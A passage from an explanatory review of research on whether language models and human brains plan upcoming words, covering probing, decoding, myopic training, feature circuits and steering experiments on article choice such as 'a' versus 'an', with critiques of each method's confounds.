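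A correct article is also weak evidence of *which* word the model expects. "An" fits "accountant", "auditor" and "actuary" equally well. Choosing between two articles conveys at most one bit, while picking out one of 458 equally likely words takes almost nine. A model could get every article in the Qwen-3 test right by sorting the descriptions into two groups, one for each article.

Position is uncertain too. A model that writes "a" where the researchers expected "an" may have been heading for "a professional accountant".

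It is also unclear whether the information concerns sound. Spelling alone can't explain Kim and Lee's results, because the direction they found using ordinary words like "banana" and "apple" also correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university". But they had labelled the words by whether "a" or "an" comes before them in Wikipedia, so the direction may only represent "takes *an*". When they asked the models whether an invented word began with a vowel sound, moving the word's representation along this direction had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers.

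Kim and Lee call the direction phonological, meaning related to sound. It seems safer to describe it as "takes *an*", since a model can learn from text alone which words follow "an". Rabovsky's network produced an article effect without representing sounds, which raises the same doubt about human readers.

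## Evidence from decoding: future words read from hidden states and from brains

A correct "an" is only weak evidence of which noun a model expects, so researchers have tried to decode the upcoming word from the model's hidden states. Neuroscientists have tried to decode it from brain recordings made just before a listener hears it. Both attempts often succeed, but it is hard to tell whether the model or the brain had represented the word in advance, because the earlier words in a text carry so much information about the later ones.

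### How to train and score a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a hidden state contains the word two positions ahead. The researcher runs the model on thousands of texts, stores the hidden state from one layer at one position in each, and notes which word the model wrote two positions later. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies the numbers in the hidden state *h* by a set of weights to give each candidate word *w* a score. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

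P(*w* | *h*) = exp(*a*_w · *h* + *b*_w) / Σ exp(*a*_v · *h* + *b*_v)

The sum is over all candidate words *v*. Training adjusts the weights *a* and the constants *b* until the words that actually followed get high probabilities, while the language model stays the same. Some probes have a small extra layer between the hidden state and the scores, which lets them detect more complicated patterns.

The researcher then tests the probe on new texts, because a probe with many weights can memorise its training examples. One common measure is the F1 score. Suppose 30 of the test stories contain a fox, and the probe answers "fox" for 40 stories and is right about 24 of them. Its precision is 24/40, or 0.6, and its recall is 24/30, or 0.8. The F1 score combines the two:

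F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.69

When a probe has to distinguish several animals, researchers often average the F1 scores for each animal, so that the probe can't do well just by recognising the most common one. Random guessing among four equally common animals scores about 0.25.

### From the next few words to a whole response

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is an early demonstration using GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New York City". The paper tests whether the hidden state at "in" already contains "York" as well as "New".

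Future Lens trained linear probes on 100,000 positions in ordinary text. It also copied single hidden states into unrelated prompts, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let the rest of the model continue from there. The best method replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to bring out the later words. It recovered the model's later tokens with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only which tokens tend to follow each other.

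That is well above the baseline, but the text was easier to predict than usual, because Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The method also supplies the words in between, so it has already been given "New" when it tests for "York". Accuracy rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%.

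Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead. They trained probes on hidden states from the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict properties of the whole response. These included its length, the number of steps in a maths solution, the animal in a story, and the option the model would pick in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasoning. If a probe did clearly better than chance, they called this "response planning".

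The table shows how well the probes predicted response length, measured by Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted ranking of the responses with the true one. The tuned models are the assistant versions. For the last column, Dong and colleagues tested the tuned models' probes on a second set of prompts.

| Model | Tuned model | Base model | Tuned model, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
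| Mistral-7B | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The correlations are high, but the question alone is a good clue to how long the answer will be. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a request for a date. Someone who had read a few hundred of a model's answers could probably rank new questions by answer length without using hidden states. The natural comparison is therefore a classifier given only the prompt text. For the tasks with fixed categories, Dong and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing, which is much easier to beat.

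They did design the prompts so that the first words of the response would not give away the property they were testing. Otherwise, if a model answered yes-or-no questions in either French or English, a probe could tell "oui" and "non" from "yes" and "no" just by detecting the language of the first word. The design blocks shortcuts through the next word, but not through the prompt. For example, one of their probes predicted whether the model's answer would be correct, and it could have succeeded by recognising difficult questions.

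Dong and colleagues' probes for animals and for correct answers were most accurate at the start and end of a response and less accurate in the middle. They suggest that models first outline the response, then handle local wording, and finally return to the plan. A simpler explanation may be that the probes were trained less on the middle, because the data combined hidden states from the end of the prompt with others from shortly before the key word or the end of the response.

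### How far ahead the information reaches

A probe may learn to solve a task itself instead of finding a solution in the model. Partly for this reason, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured mutual information instead. They trained a separate network to compress the hidden states of a prompt into one of a limited number of codes, *A*. They did the same for the final hidden state at each later position, which gave a second code, *B*. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together:

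I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The mutual information is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other. They measured it in small models they had trained on artificial tasks. In one task, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar. The mutual information was highest for the next token and fell to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later.

In another task, the model was given a list of connections between numbered points and had to write a route from a start to a goal, and the information about later steps stayed high. On the shorter routes, which had two points between the start and the goal, the prompt's hidden states contained more information about the second point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to working backwards from the goal. They also point out that the list of connections leaves less doubt about the point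 next to the goal. A model could therefore have information about that point before working out a route.

Each of these problems had two correct routes and a decoy that did not solve it. When models with ordinary next-token training wrote one correct route, their hidden states had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the other correct route as with the decoy. On longer routes the ratio was 1.45. This suggests that the models work out more about the connections than a single answer requires. But the model never writes the second route, so information about it is not lookahead. Finding a possible continuation in a hidden state therefore doesn't show that the model has chosen it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only for comparisons within a task, not as a direct measure of planning.

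### Why decoding can succeed without lookahead

If a model always writes its most probable token, as in the experiments by Dong and colleagues, the prompt determines the whole response. A powerful enough probe could therefore predict later words from the prompt alone, by doing the same computation as the model. Researchers keep probes simple so that a success is more likely to reflect computation the model has already done.

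But even a simple probe can rely on the topic of the text. Suppose stories come in four equally common settings, each with its own usual animal, which the model writes 65% of the time. A probe that detected only the setting would be right 65% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It would be this accurate even if the model didn't settle on an animal until just before writing it. Similarly, a probe that finds "accountant" at the end of "Someone who handles financial records is" may be detecting "financial records".

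A probe can also use information about the next word. "York" often follows "New", so a probe can guess "York" by detecting that the model is about to write "New". The N400 at "kite" is ambiguous for a similar reason.

A failed probe also doesn't show that the information is missing. In the experiments by Pal and colleagues, the trained prompt recovered later words better than a linear probe did for every type of token they examined, so the hidden states contained information that the linear probe missed.

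### Preparing for later words, or helping by accident

Even if a hidden state contains a later word, the model may not have computed it for later use. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, a model computes something because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help with the next token. Breadcrumbs are results that the model computes for the next token and that happen to be useful again later.

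Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because the model's later predictions use its earlier hidden states. Let ℓ_j be the prediction error at position *j*, and θ_i the model's parameters as it uses them at position *i*. Training changes the parameters according to this sum:

Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i

When *j* equals *i*, the term improves the prediction at the current position, and when *j* is greater than *i*, it changes the current computation to reduce a later error. Wu and colleagues removed all the later-error terms and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still use its earlier hidden states, but training never rewards it for preparing them for later use. If it predicts text as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance.

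They first tried this on an artificial task that a small model can do well only by preparing. At some positions, the model had to add up the results of a calculation on each of the ten previous inputs, which is much easier if it does each calculation as the input arrives. Models with ordinary training learned to do the calculations early, even when only 1% of positions needed the sum. Myopic models did little or no better than a model that always answered zero.

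On ordinary English, preparation mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 from scratch and measured their average surprisal, using natural logarithms. They also trained a version that could not use earlier hidden states.

| Version of GPT-2 | Average surprisal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier hidden states | 5.33 |

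Access to earlier hidden states reduced surprisal by 2.05, and myopic training lost only 0.12 of this, or about 6%. So a small model can get most of the benefit of earlier context from breadcrumbs. The loss from myopic training was larger in bigger models from the Pythia family, which Wu and colleagues tested at up to 2.8 billion parameters. That comparison is less clean because they started from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way. They also used passages of only 64 tokens, which leaves little room for long-range preparation. But even 2.8 billion parameters is small by current standards, so the finding that the loss grows with size is probably more relevant to today's models than the GPT-2 result.

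Myopic training doesn't prevent the circuit sharing that Rofin and colleagues describe, so a myopic model could still compute a later word early even though training doesn't reward it for doing so.

A small gap is not evidence against lookahead, because these distinctions are about why a model represents a later word. If a model represents "accountant" at "is" only because this helps it choose "an", the representation is a breadcrumb, but it is still lookahead.

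### The animal-story experiment

An intervention can test whether a model uses what a probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen tried one on the animal stories that Dong and colleagues had used, taking the first sentences of 1,000 short children's stories and asking each model to continue each story with one sentence that introduces a new animal. They kept only the stories that led to one of the model's four most common animals, which usually left at least 600.

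They then trained a probe to predict the animal from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3 8B, the average F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first, close to the original result. Qwen-3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters scored almost 0.6, while the other Qwen-3 models stayed below 0.5. Since the test set would have been about 120 stories, small differences between these scores mean little. The probe's success at the second layer of Llama-3 is more interesting, because the model had done very little computation by then. Such early success would make sense if the probe were mostly detecting the topic of the story.

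Next, Hanna and Ameisen paired each story with another for which the same model had written a different animal. While the model continued the first story, they replaced its hidden states at the last token of the prompt, at every layer, with those from the second story. This makes the model begin its sentence as it would have in the second story. Later positions also receive the replaced states when they draw on that token. If those states contain the model's choice of animal, the model should write the second story's animal.

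It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they tested. (They could not include the 32-billion-parameter model because their software did not support it.) In more than 70% of cases, the animal did not change. Some of the matches may also be coincidences. If a different first word led the model to one of the other three animals at random, it would produce the second story's animal about a third of the time.

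This is strong evidence that the information the probe found does little to determine the animal, but Hanna and Ameisen mention some complications. The replacement worked better on Llama-3 8B, the only one of their models that Dong and colleagues had also studied, than on the Qwen-3 models. If several representations together determine the animal, an experimenter would have to change all of them to get a large effect, and some could be at earlier positions, where the model still had its hidden states for the first story. Replacing those too would not help, since that would amount to giving the model the second story to read.

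Hanna and Ameisen have another reason to doubt that the models were planning. In one story, Mia and her father are polishing their car when "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". Many other animals could be small and curious, so the words before "fox" show no sign that the model was preparing for a fox in particular. This is a good argument against backward planning, but a weaker one against the model having already chosen the fox.

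Hidden states may still carry later words despite this result. Pal and colleagues moved a single hidden state into another text and often recovered the next few tokens, though only with a trained prompt and with the intermediate tokens supplied. "Fox" is the seventh word of its sentence, so the model can select an animal well after it starts writing.

### Brain activity before a word begins

In 2022, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported that people's brains represent a word up to two seconds before they hear it. The participants listened to a 30-minute podcast while electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded brain activity, a method called electrocorticography. This seemed like more direct evidence of prediction than the N400, because the activity came before the word.

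The analysis resembles a probe in reverse. The researchers represent each word by an embedding from a language model and use it to predict the brain signal at a fixed time before or after the word begins:

predicted signal at time *t* = β_t · embedding of the word

They fit a separate set of weights β_t for each time and electrode, then measure how well the predictions correlate with the real signal. A positive correlation at one second before the word means the word's embedding helps predict brain activity at that moment. Goldstein and colleagues found such correlations, which were stronger for more predictable words.

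The embedding of an upcoming word can correlate with brain activity even if the brain predicts nothing, because earlier and later words are related. Just before someone hears "York", the brain is often responding to "New". Since the two words often occur together, the regression can learn to predict the brain's response to "New" from the embedding of "York".

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested this explanation by replacing the brain signal with the sound of the speech. A sound recording can't predict the next word, but the same analysis found both patterns in natural speech. A word's embedding helped to predict the sound before the word, and helped more when the word was more predictable. Both patterns also appeared in the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used.

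Goldstein and colleagues had already tried to correct for relations between words by removing repeated word pairs and, in another analysis, the part of each word's embedding that it shares with its neighbours. But when Schönmann and colleagues made similar corrections, both patterns remained in the sound. They explain that changing the embeddings doesn't remove the relations between words from the signal itself. They propose that brain activity before a word should count as evidence of prediction only if the effect is larger than in a passive system such as the sound recording, which it wasn't in their data.

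Nieuwland and colleagues ran a similar check in the a/an replication by measuring the slope before the article appeared. In both cases, the researchers applied the analysis where the effect could not exist and still found a similar pattern.

One reviewer asked Schönmann and colleagues whether this difference matters, since people learn which words go together and may use that knowledge to predict. They answered that a recording also contains those relations but does not use them to predict. Another reviewer pointed out that prediction might still explain part of the brain activity. Schönmann and colleagues agreed that this is an important question, but said that they aimed to examine what counts as evidence, and that this kind of analysis cannot separate the two causes. Their answer seems right. Their result removes the support that the earlier finding gave to prediction, without showing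 that the brain doesn't predict.

### Whether the brain uses the same code before and after a word

Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, used the podcast recordings and about ten hours of magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They found the same correlations before a word, even after removing the influence of the eight previous words from each embedding. They concluded that correlations between neighbouring embeddings could not explain the effect. However, a similar correction also left the effect in place in the speech recordings, which casts doubt on this conclusion.

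Azizpour and colleagues then asked whether the activity before a word resembles the brain's response to the word itself. If the brain activates "York" early, weights fitted about 300 milliseconds after "York" began should also work before it began. The weights worked only in a short period just before the word, which could account for at most about 400 milliseconds of the earlier effect. When the researchers removed the part of the earlier activity predictable from the later activity, this overlap disappeared, but most of the correlation before the word remained. In another test, adding the next word's embedding to the analysis improved the predictions only after the listener had heard that word.

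This is good evidence that most of the activity before a word is not an early version of the response to it. But a reviewer of *Reassessing prediction in the brain* argued that the evidence rules out only one strong form of prediction. The brain could represent an expected word differently from a heard word, for example as a set of likely meanings. The objection is fair, but such a representation would need its own test, because the correlation before the word can also arise without any prediction.

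### A passive control for language models

Researchers could run a similar control on language models. To check whether a probe on Llama-3 finds Llama-3's own choice of animal, they could train the same kind of probe on a second model given the same stories, still using the animals that Llama-3 wrote as labels. The second model has no part in Llama-3's choice, so the second probe's score would show how well a probe can do from the story alone. Shuffling the labels, a common check on probes, would not show this, because it also breaks the link between the story and the animal.

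The second model should be about as capable as the first, or its probe might do worse only because the model processes the stories less well. The two models might also tend to write the same animals, in which case the control could hide a real choice that both had made. The most useful stories would therefore be those in which the models write different animals. If a probe on Llama-3 still predicted Llama-3's animal in those stories, and a probe on the other model did not, the story's topic would be a much less likely explanation.

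## Evidence from intervention: changing the planned noun and watching the article

A probe can decode the animal in a story from hidden states that have little effect on which animal the model writes. To find out whether a model uses a representation of "accountant" to choose "an", a researcher has to change that representation and measure whether the article changes.

A researcher can suppress a model's representation of the noun without changing any words in the sentence, which nobody can do with human readers. If the model has only memorised that sentences about financial records continue with "an", the probability of "an" should barely change. If the choice of article depends on the noun, "an" should become less likely.

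### A neuron that promotes "an"

Miller and Neo (2023), in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, used an intervention to study how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". They had trouble finding a prompt for which the model preferred "an", and settled on GPT-2 Large with a prompt in which someone picks a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%, but preferred "a" when they changed "apple" to "lemon".

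Each layer of such a model has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the information at each position separately, using thousands of units called neurons. Miller and Neo ran the lemon prompt again but replaced the activity of one part with its activity from the apple prompt, a method called activation patching. They measured how far this moved the model back towards "an":

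recovery = (*D*_patched − *D*_lemon) / (*D*_apple − *D*_lemon)

*D* is the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a", where a logit is the score the model converts into a token's probability. Replacing the whole MLP in layer 31 gave a recovery of 49%, and replacing only neuron 892 in that MLP gave 50%. The neuron's output closely matches the vector for "an", so activating it directly raises the probability of "an". Across about ten million tokens, the model also predicted "an" more often when this neuron was more active.

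This is good evidence that the neuron helps to produce "an", but it doesn't explain how the model anticipates the noun. The neuron could become active because the model anticipates "apple", or because it has memorised that "an" follows certain phrases. The prompt also contains "apple", and Miller and Neo found signs that attention in layer 26 brings information about it to the word "picked", so the model may have copied the noun from the text without working it out. They wrote that they still had no full answer to their original question.

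### Two definitions of planning

Hanna and Ameisen require the planned word to come at least two tokens after the end of the input, which leaves room for a word like "an" before it. The same internal representation must also meet both of their conditions, forward and backward planning. In the sentence about financial records, suppressing that representation should therefore make both "accountant" (forward planning) and "an" (backward planning) less likely. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes representations that a probe can detect, which it calls "planning-compatible", from places in the model where patching changes the output.

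Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea into a procedure that looks for features passing two tests. A feature is a component of the model's activations that ideally stands for one concept. To pass the first test, future-token encoding, the feature must promote a token that the model will write later. For the second, precursor influence, they subtract the feature at an earlier position and let the model continue. The feature passes if the next token changes, at least one token between the next token and the later one changes, and the later token disappears.

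Taken literally, this definition excludes the a/an task, because no token comes between "an" and "accountant". Nainani and colleagues presumably did not intend this, since they write that their criteria work at any distance of one token or more. Their definition is also looser than Hanna and Ameisen's in one way, because precursor influence requires only that the earlier words change, not that they suit the planned word. An intervention that simply disrupted the model could meet that requirement, so Nainani and colleagues left out cases where the output became nonsense.

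They applied the procedure to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on 60 short Python tasks that it had solved. One task was to sort a list by the second value in each entry, and the model wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. When the researchers intervened just before the comma to suppress features that promote "1", the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote "1". Like an article, the comma is correct only if something suitable follows. But the instructions had already asked for sorting by the second value, so the features may have represented that request rather than the later token.

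Nainani and colleagues could classify only 24 of the 60 tasks. The model planned in 13 and improvised in the other 11, where the later token's features mattered only just before the model wrote it. They found no clear rule for when the model planned and when it improvised, and it also improvised on the one rhyming couplet they tried. The version of Gemma without assistant training solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It still planned in many of these, sometimes for the wrong token. They concluded that assistant training improves planning but doesn't create it. This is plausible, but 13 tasks is a small sample for the comparison.

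### How transcoders split a model into features

Hanna and Ameisen avoided working with single neurons, which they describe as often responding to several unrelated concepts. They used transcoders, separate networks trained to imitate the model's MLPs. For an MLP with input *h*, a transcoder computes

*z* = *f*(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

MLP output ≈ *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

The function *f* turns negative numbers into zero. Each number in *z* is the activation of one feature, and the Qwen-3 transcoders have 163,840 features in every layer. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLP's output with as few active features as possible, which encourages each feature to stand for a single concept. To work out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and at the tokens whose logits it raises or lowers.

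The researchers next examine how the features affect each other on a particular input. They replace every MLP with its transcoder and add an error term for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so the output stays exactly the same. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on every other, and the factors that rescale the hidden states. The input to each feature is then a weighted sum of the earlier features' activations, so the researchers can calculate exactly how much one feature directly contributes to another.

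The result is a feature circuit, a network of arrows from the input words through the features to the output. The researchers group features that seem to mean the same thing and label the groups by hand. The calculation holds attention fixed, so a circuit leaves out any influence a feature has by changing where the model attends.

### From "financial records" to "an"

One of their circuits explains why Qwen-3 14B writes "an" when the prompt gives a completed example about a biologist and then "Someone who handles financial records is". At the word "is", features for accounting are active, along with features that promote tokens starting with "acc". Both strengthen features that promote the article "an", which raise its logit. The accounting features also respond to the word "accountant" in ordinary text, so they count as planning features because of their role in this sentence, not because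 they are specialised for planning.

Hanna and Ameisen estimated how much of the circuit's total influence on the output passes through planning features. The share was small, which they expected because much of the circuit predicts only that some article will come next and promotes both "a" and "an". On items that take "an", the share tended to be larger when the model chose correctly, while on items that take "a" it tended to be smaller, though that difference was weaker.

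### Removing and strengthening the planning features

A circuit is a hypothesis about how the model works, so the researchers tested it by changing the planning features, which they selected automatically. A feature counted as a planning feature if it was active at "is" and either promoted the intended noun (or its first part) or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. The rule didn't involve "a" or "an", so it did not guarantee an effect on the article.

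On items where a model had chosen the right article, setting its planning features to zero lowered the probability of that article only when it was "an". On items where a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying the features' activations by five greatly raised the probability of "an" when "an" was correct, but did almost nothing when "a" was correct.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the planning features matter mostly when the model has to overcome its general preference for "a". The way they measured the effect would also contribute to the asymmetry. Suppose a model gives "an" a probability of 10% without a representation of the coming noun, and that representing "accountant" multiplies the odds of "an" by 20 while representing "therapist" divides them by 20. Removing the noun's representation would lower the probability of the correct article from 69% to 10% for "accountant", but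 only from 99.4% to 90% for "therapist". The first drop is about six times as large as the second, even though both nouns change the odds by the same factor. Measuring changes in the odds would have been a fairer comparison.

Even so, the tests give little evidence that a planned noun such as "therapist" makes a model write "a". DeLong and colleagues predicted an effect in sentences favouring either article, but the model results support it only for "an".

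Multiplying the features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often write "a" when they should write "an". When these models failed on items that required "an", they had far fewer active planning features than when they succeeded. The 14-billion-parameter model had many in both cases, and the two smallest models had very few in either. This suggests that the mid-sized models can already use a planned noun to choose the article but often don't represent the noun strongly enough.

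The researchers then checked whether the planning features affected "an" directly. Since "accountant" usually follows "an", the accounting features might promote "an" without acting through the article features. To test this, they changed the planning features again but froze all the others, leaving only direct effects. Setting the planning features to zero now did less harm, and multiplying them hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect therefore passes through other features, as the circuit suggests. This shows how the model gets from noun to article, but a direct effect would arguably have met their definition of backward planning too, since the noun's representation would still have caused the model to write "an".

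As a baseline, they changed the same number of randomly chosen features that were active at the same position. Setting these to zero occasionally did some harm, and multiplying them did not help, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the main results. But most random features probably have nothing to do with accountants, so the baseline can't show whether the accounting features represent the coming noun or just the topic of the sentence. A closer comparison would use features that respond to finance but don't promote "accountant". If changing those had as much effect on "an", the model could be predicting the article directly from the topic.

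### Whether "an accountant" is one stored phrase

A human reader might remember "fly a kite" as a whole phrase, and a model might similarly treat "an accountant" as one word that takes several tokens. The representation would then stand for the whole phrase, and the model would write "an" because the phrase starts that way, rather than adjusting the article to suit a separately chosen noun.

Hanna and Ameisen answer with the subtraction task, where the model has to choose "is" before the number 1. They think it much less plausible that a model stores "is 1 dog left" as a single word. The circuits for this task contain features for the number 1, which activate features that promote "is". Setting the planning features to zero generally made "is" less likely, and multiplying them made it more likely. As in the a/an task, the interventions affected only the rarer form, and did less when the researchers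 blocked indirect effects.

This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Of the possible answers, only 1 takes "is", and it comes right after the verb, so a model could still have learned "is 1" as a short sequence. A sentence such as "Now there is only 1" would be a better test, because the verb must agree with the number even with a word between them. In "an old kite", by contrast, the article depends on "old" rather than "kite".

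The model may also produce "is" because it represents the answer as singular, without representing the number 1. Maar and colleagues call this improvisation and tried to rule it out in Gemma3 27B. They wrote 80 questions about objects that people had lost, half with the answer 1 and half with the answer 3. From 30 questions of each kind, they calculated the average difference between the model's hidden states for the two answers. They then steered the model by adding this difference to its hidden state at the question mark of each remaining question, and recorded how often the verb and the number changed.

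| Correct answer | Steered towards | Verb changed | Number changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |

Steering towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in about half of cases but never changed the number. We would expect this if the steering had altered only whether the answer was singular or plural, so it fits improvisation better than planning. Steering towards 1 occasionally changed both. For one question about keys, the model wrote "is" in 93% of runs and "1" in 58%. With ten test questions of each kind, one question like this could account for nearly all of the 9.4% average.

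Maar and colleagues also checked whether the number had changed only because the verb had. They supplied "is" without steering, and the model never continued with "1", so the steering must have affected the number by some route other than the verb. This control works because Gemma3 27B keeps the right number after the wrong verb. The larger Qwen-3 models tend to write "1" after "is" whatever the correct answer, so the same check could not have separated the two explanations in those models. Maar and colleagues call their evidence for planning suggestive, which seems right, given how much of it may depend on one question.

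### Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

In Hanna and Ameisen's Spanish task, the article depends on the noun's gender. A typical item describes a sea animal with eight tentacles, and the model should continue with *el pulpo*, "the octopus". The interventions had little effect in any of the Qwen-3 models.

The main reason seems to be that the researchers found far fewer planning features to change than in the a/an task, even though they accepted features for either the Spanish or the English word. The features they found often responded to the English word, which has no gender, so the model would need a further step to get from "octopus" to *el*. This is weak evidence against planning in Spanish, because the researchers could not suppress representations they hadn't found. Still, the English result has not carried over to gendered articles, which give the clearest evidence in human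 readers.

The models did better in Chinese, which they handle well. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, a little like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and the choice of measure word depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that each need a different measure word, including one about knights on four horses and one about a bird singing in a cage. For every pair of sentences, they then suppressed the planning features for one sentence's noun and strengthened those for the other's.

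This made the model write the other sentence's measure word in about 20% of cases for the smallest model and 52.2% for the most successful. Getting the model to switch to one alternative out of many is a more demanding test than making the correct word more or less likely. The direct effects alone were about half as large. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun's features promote them directly. Ten sentences give only 90 pairs, though, and each sentence appears in 18 of them, so one unusual sentence could considerably change the total.

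In another experiment, Hanna and Ameisen took planning features from the a/an task and strengthened them while the models continued unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun, but usually without "a" or "an" before it. Hanna and Ameisen treat this as further evidence that the planning features don't promote the articles directly.

It could also mean that a representation of the noun has little effect on the words before it unless the context calls for "a" or "an". The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a story can mention "the accountant" or "her accountant", which need neither. A more informative measure would be how often the indefinite article was correct when the model wrote one before the noun.

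### Replacing one noun with another

Suppressing "accountant" shows that something about it matters for "an". Replacing it with a noun that takes "a" should do more, and change the article as well as the noun. Maar and colleagues tried this with pairs such as "eye" and "heart", in 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each noun they had 13 questions that suggested it without naming it, and they calculated

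steering vector = 1.5 × (average hidden state for "heart" − average hidden state for "eye")

They added the vector at a single layer and position near the end of a new question about the eye, before the model had begun to answer. In all 23 models, the articles shifted toward the form the new noun required. The new noun also became more common, but the steered models wrote "heart" much less often than when asked about the heart. Steering worked better on questions that either noun could answer, such as one about an endangered large mammal, where both "elephant" and "whale" fit. The researchers suggest that when a question points clearly to one answer, the model represents that answer in several places, so changing it in one place is not enough.

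The result is impressively consistent across models, but the steering vector may contain more than the noun. Every pair has one noun that takes "a" and one that takes "an", so the vector also includes any general difference between the two groups. Adding it could change the article and the noun separately. Steering from "eye" to "ear" would be a useful control, since the noun should change while the article stays the same. Maar and colleagues also counted articles and nouns separately, so their percentages don't show how often the article and noun changed together in the same answer.

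Kim and Lee changed only the property that decides the article. They had already found a direction, *d*, that separates words that take "an" from words that take "a". To find the corresponding direction one position earlier, they adapted the method from Future Lens. They trained a matrix *W* to turn the hidden state just before the article into a forecast of the hidden state at the article, from which the model predicts the following word. Because they required *W* to be a pure rotation, its transpose reverses it:

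*s* = *W*ᵀ*d* / ‖*W*ᵀ*d*‖

They then set the hidden state's component along *s* to its average value for the other article. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, this reversed the choice of article in up to 84 to 90% of cases. Similar experiments worked in a much larger Llama model and in French and Italian, where articles also depend on the next word's sound (*le livre* but *l'école*, *un libro* but *uno studente*). The table shows how often the actual next word was among the forecast's top five, for articles and for randomly chosen words.

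| Model | Language | Forecast correct after articles | Forecast correct after random words | Articles reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | English | 81.8% | 45.1% | 86.1% |
| Lucie-7B | French | 94.8% | 57.0% | 74.9% |
| Minerva-7B | Italian | 91.4% | 36.9% | 66.3% |

Unlike the interventions on Qwen-3, these worked in both directions. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they changed "a" to "an" in 79.7% of cases and "an" to "a" in 92.5%. The forecasts are less impressive than they look, because Kim and Lee used only passages where the model's first choices matched the actual article and the word after it.

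They conclude that the model forecasts the next word and uses its sound to choose the article. But near the last layer, the hidden state already shows whether the model is about to write "a" or "an", and *W* could have learned to predict the following word's opening sound from that. Reversing *W* would then recover the model's choice of article, and changing that choice would change the article whether or not the model had forecast the next word.

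The timing gives some support to this worry. In the French and Italian models, the forecast is already accurate in the middle layers, but steering becomes effective only in the last few. If the forecast word determined the article, we might expect steering to work in the middle layers too, since later layers could still use the change. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they have not identified the computation that links the forecast to the article. We could check this worry by comparing *s* with the direction that separates "a" from "an" in the model's output. If the two were nearly the same, we would learn little from the experiment about the following word.

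### What interventions can get wrong

An intervention can push a model into a state that ordinary text never produces. When Nainani and colleagues subtracted features very strongly, Gemma sometimes wrote strings of quotation marks or kept repeating "the". The planned token then disappears because the model has stopped working properly. Multiplying an activation by five carries a similar risk. Setting a feature to zero is gentler, because most transcoder features are zero on any given input. Kim and Lee's method of moving to the average value for the other article is also gentler.

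Strengthening a feature also tests something different from removing it. If a model writes "a" but switches to "an" when a researcher multiplies the accounting features by five, the model can use a strong representation of "accountant" to choose the article, but it evidently didn't do so without the intervention. The zeroing results are more relevant to what a model does in ordinary use.

Researchers can also exaggerate an effect by looking at the results to choose what to change. Maar and colleagues used the layer and position where steering worked best, much as an EEG researcher might choose the electrodes with the largest response. Choosing the layer and position on one set of questions and reporting the effect on another would avoid this. Hanna and Ameisen's method is safer because they select features by their connection to the noun and then measure the article, though they have to assume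 that they guessed the model's noun correctly. Nainani and colleagues checked whether any of the tokens a feature promotes appears later in the output. They found features that passed both of their tests even though only one of the ten most promoted tokens was relevant, so some of those matches may be accidental.

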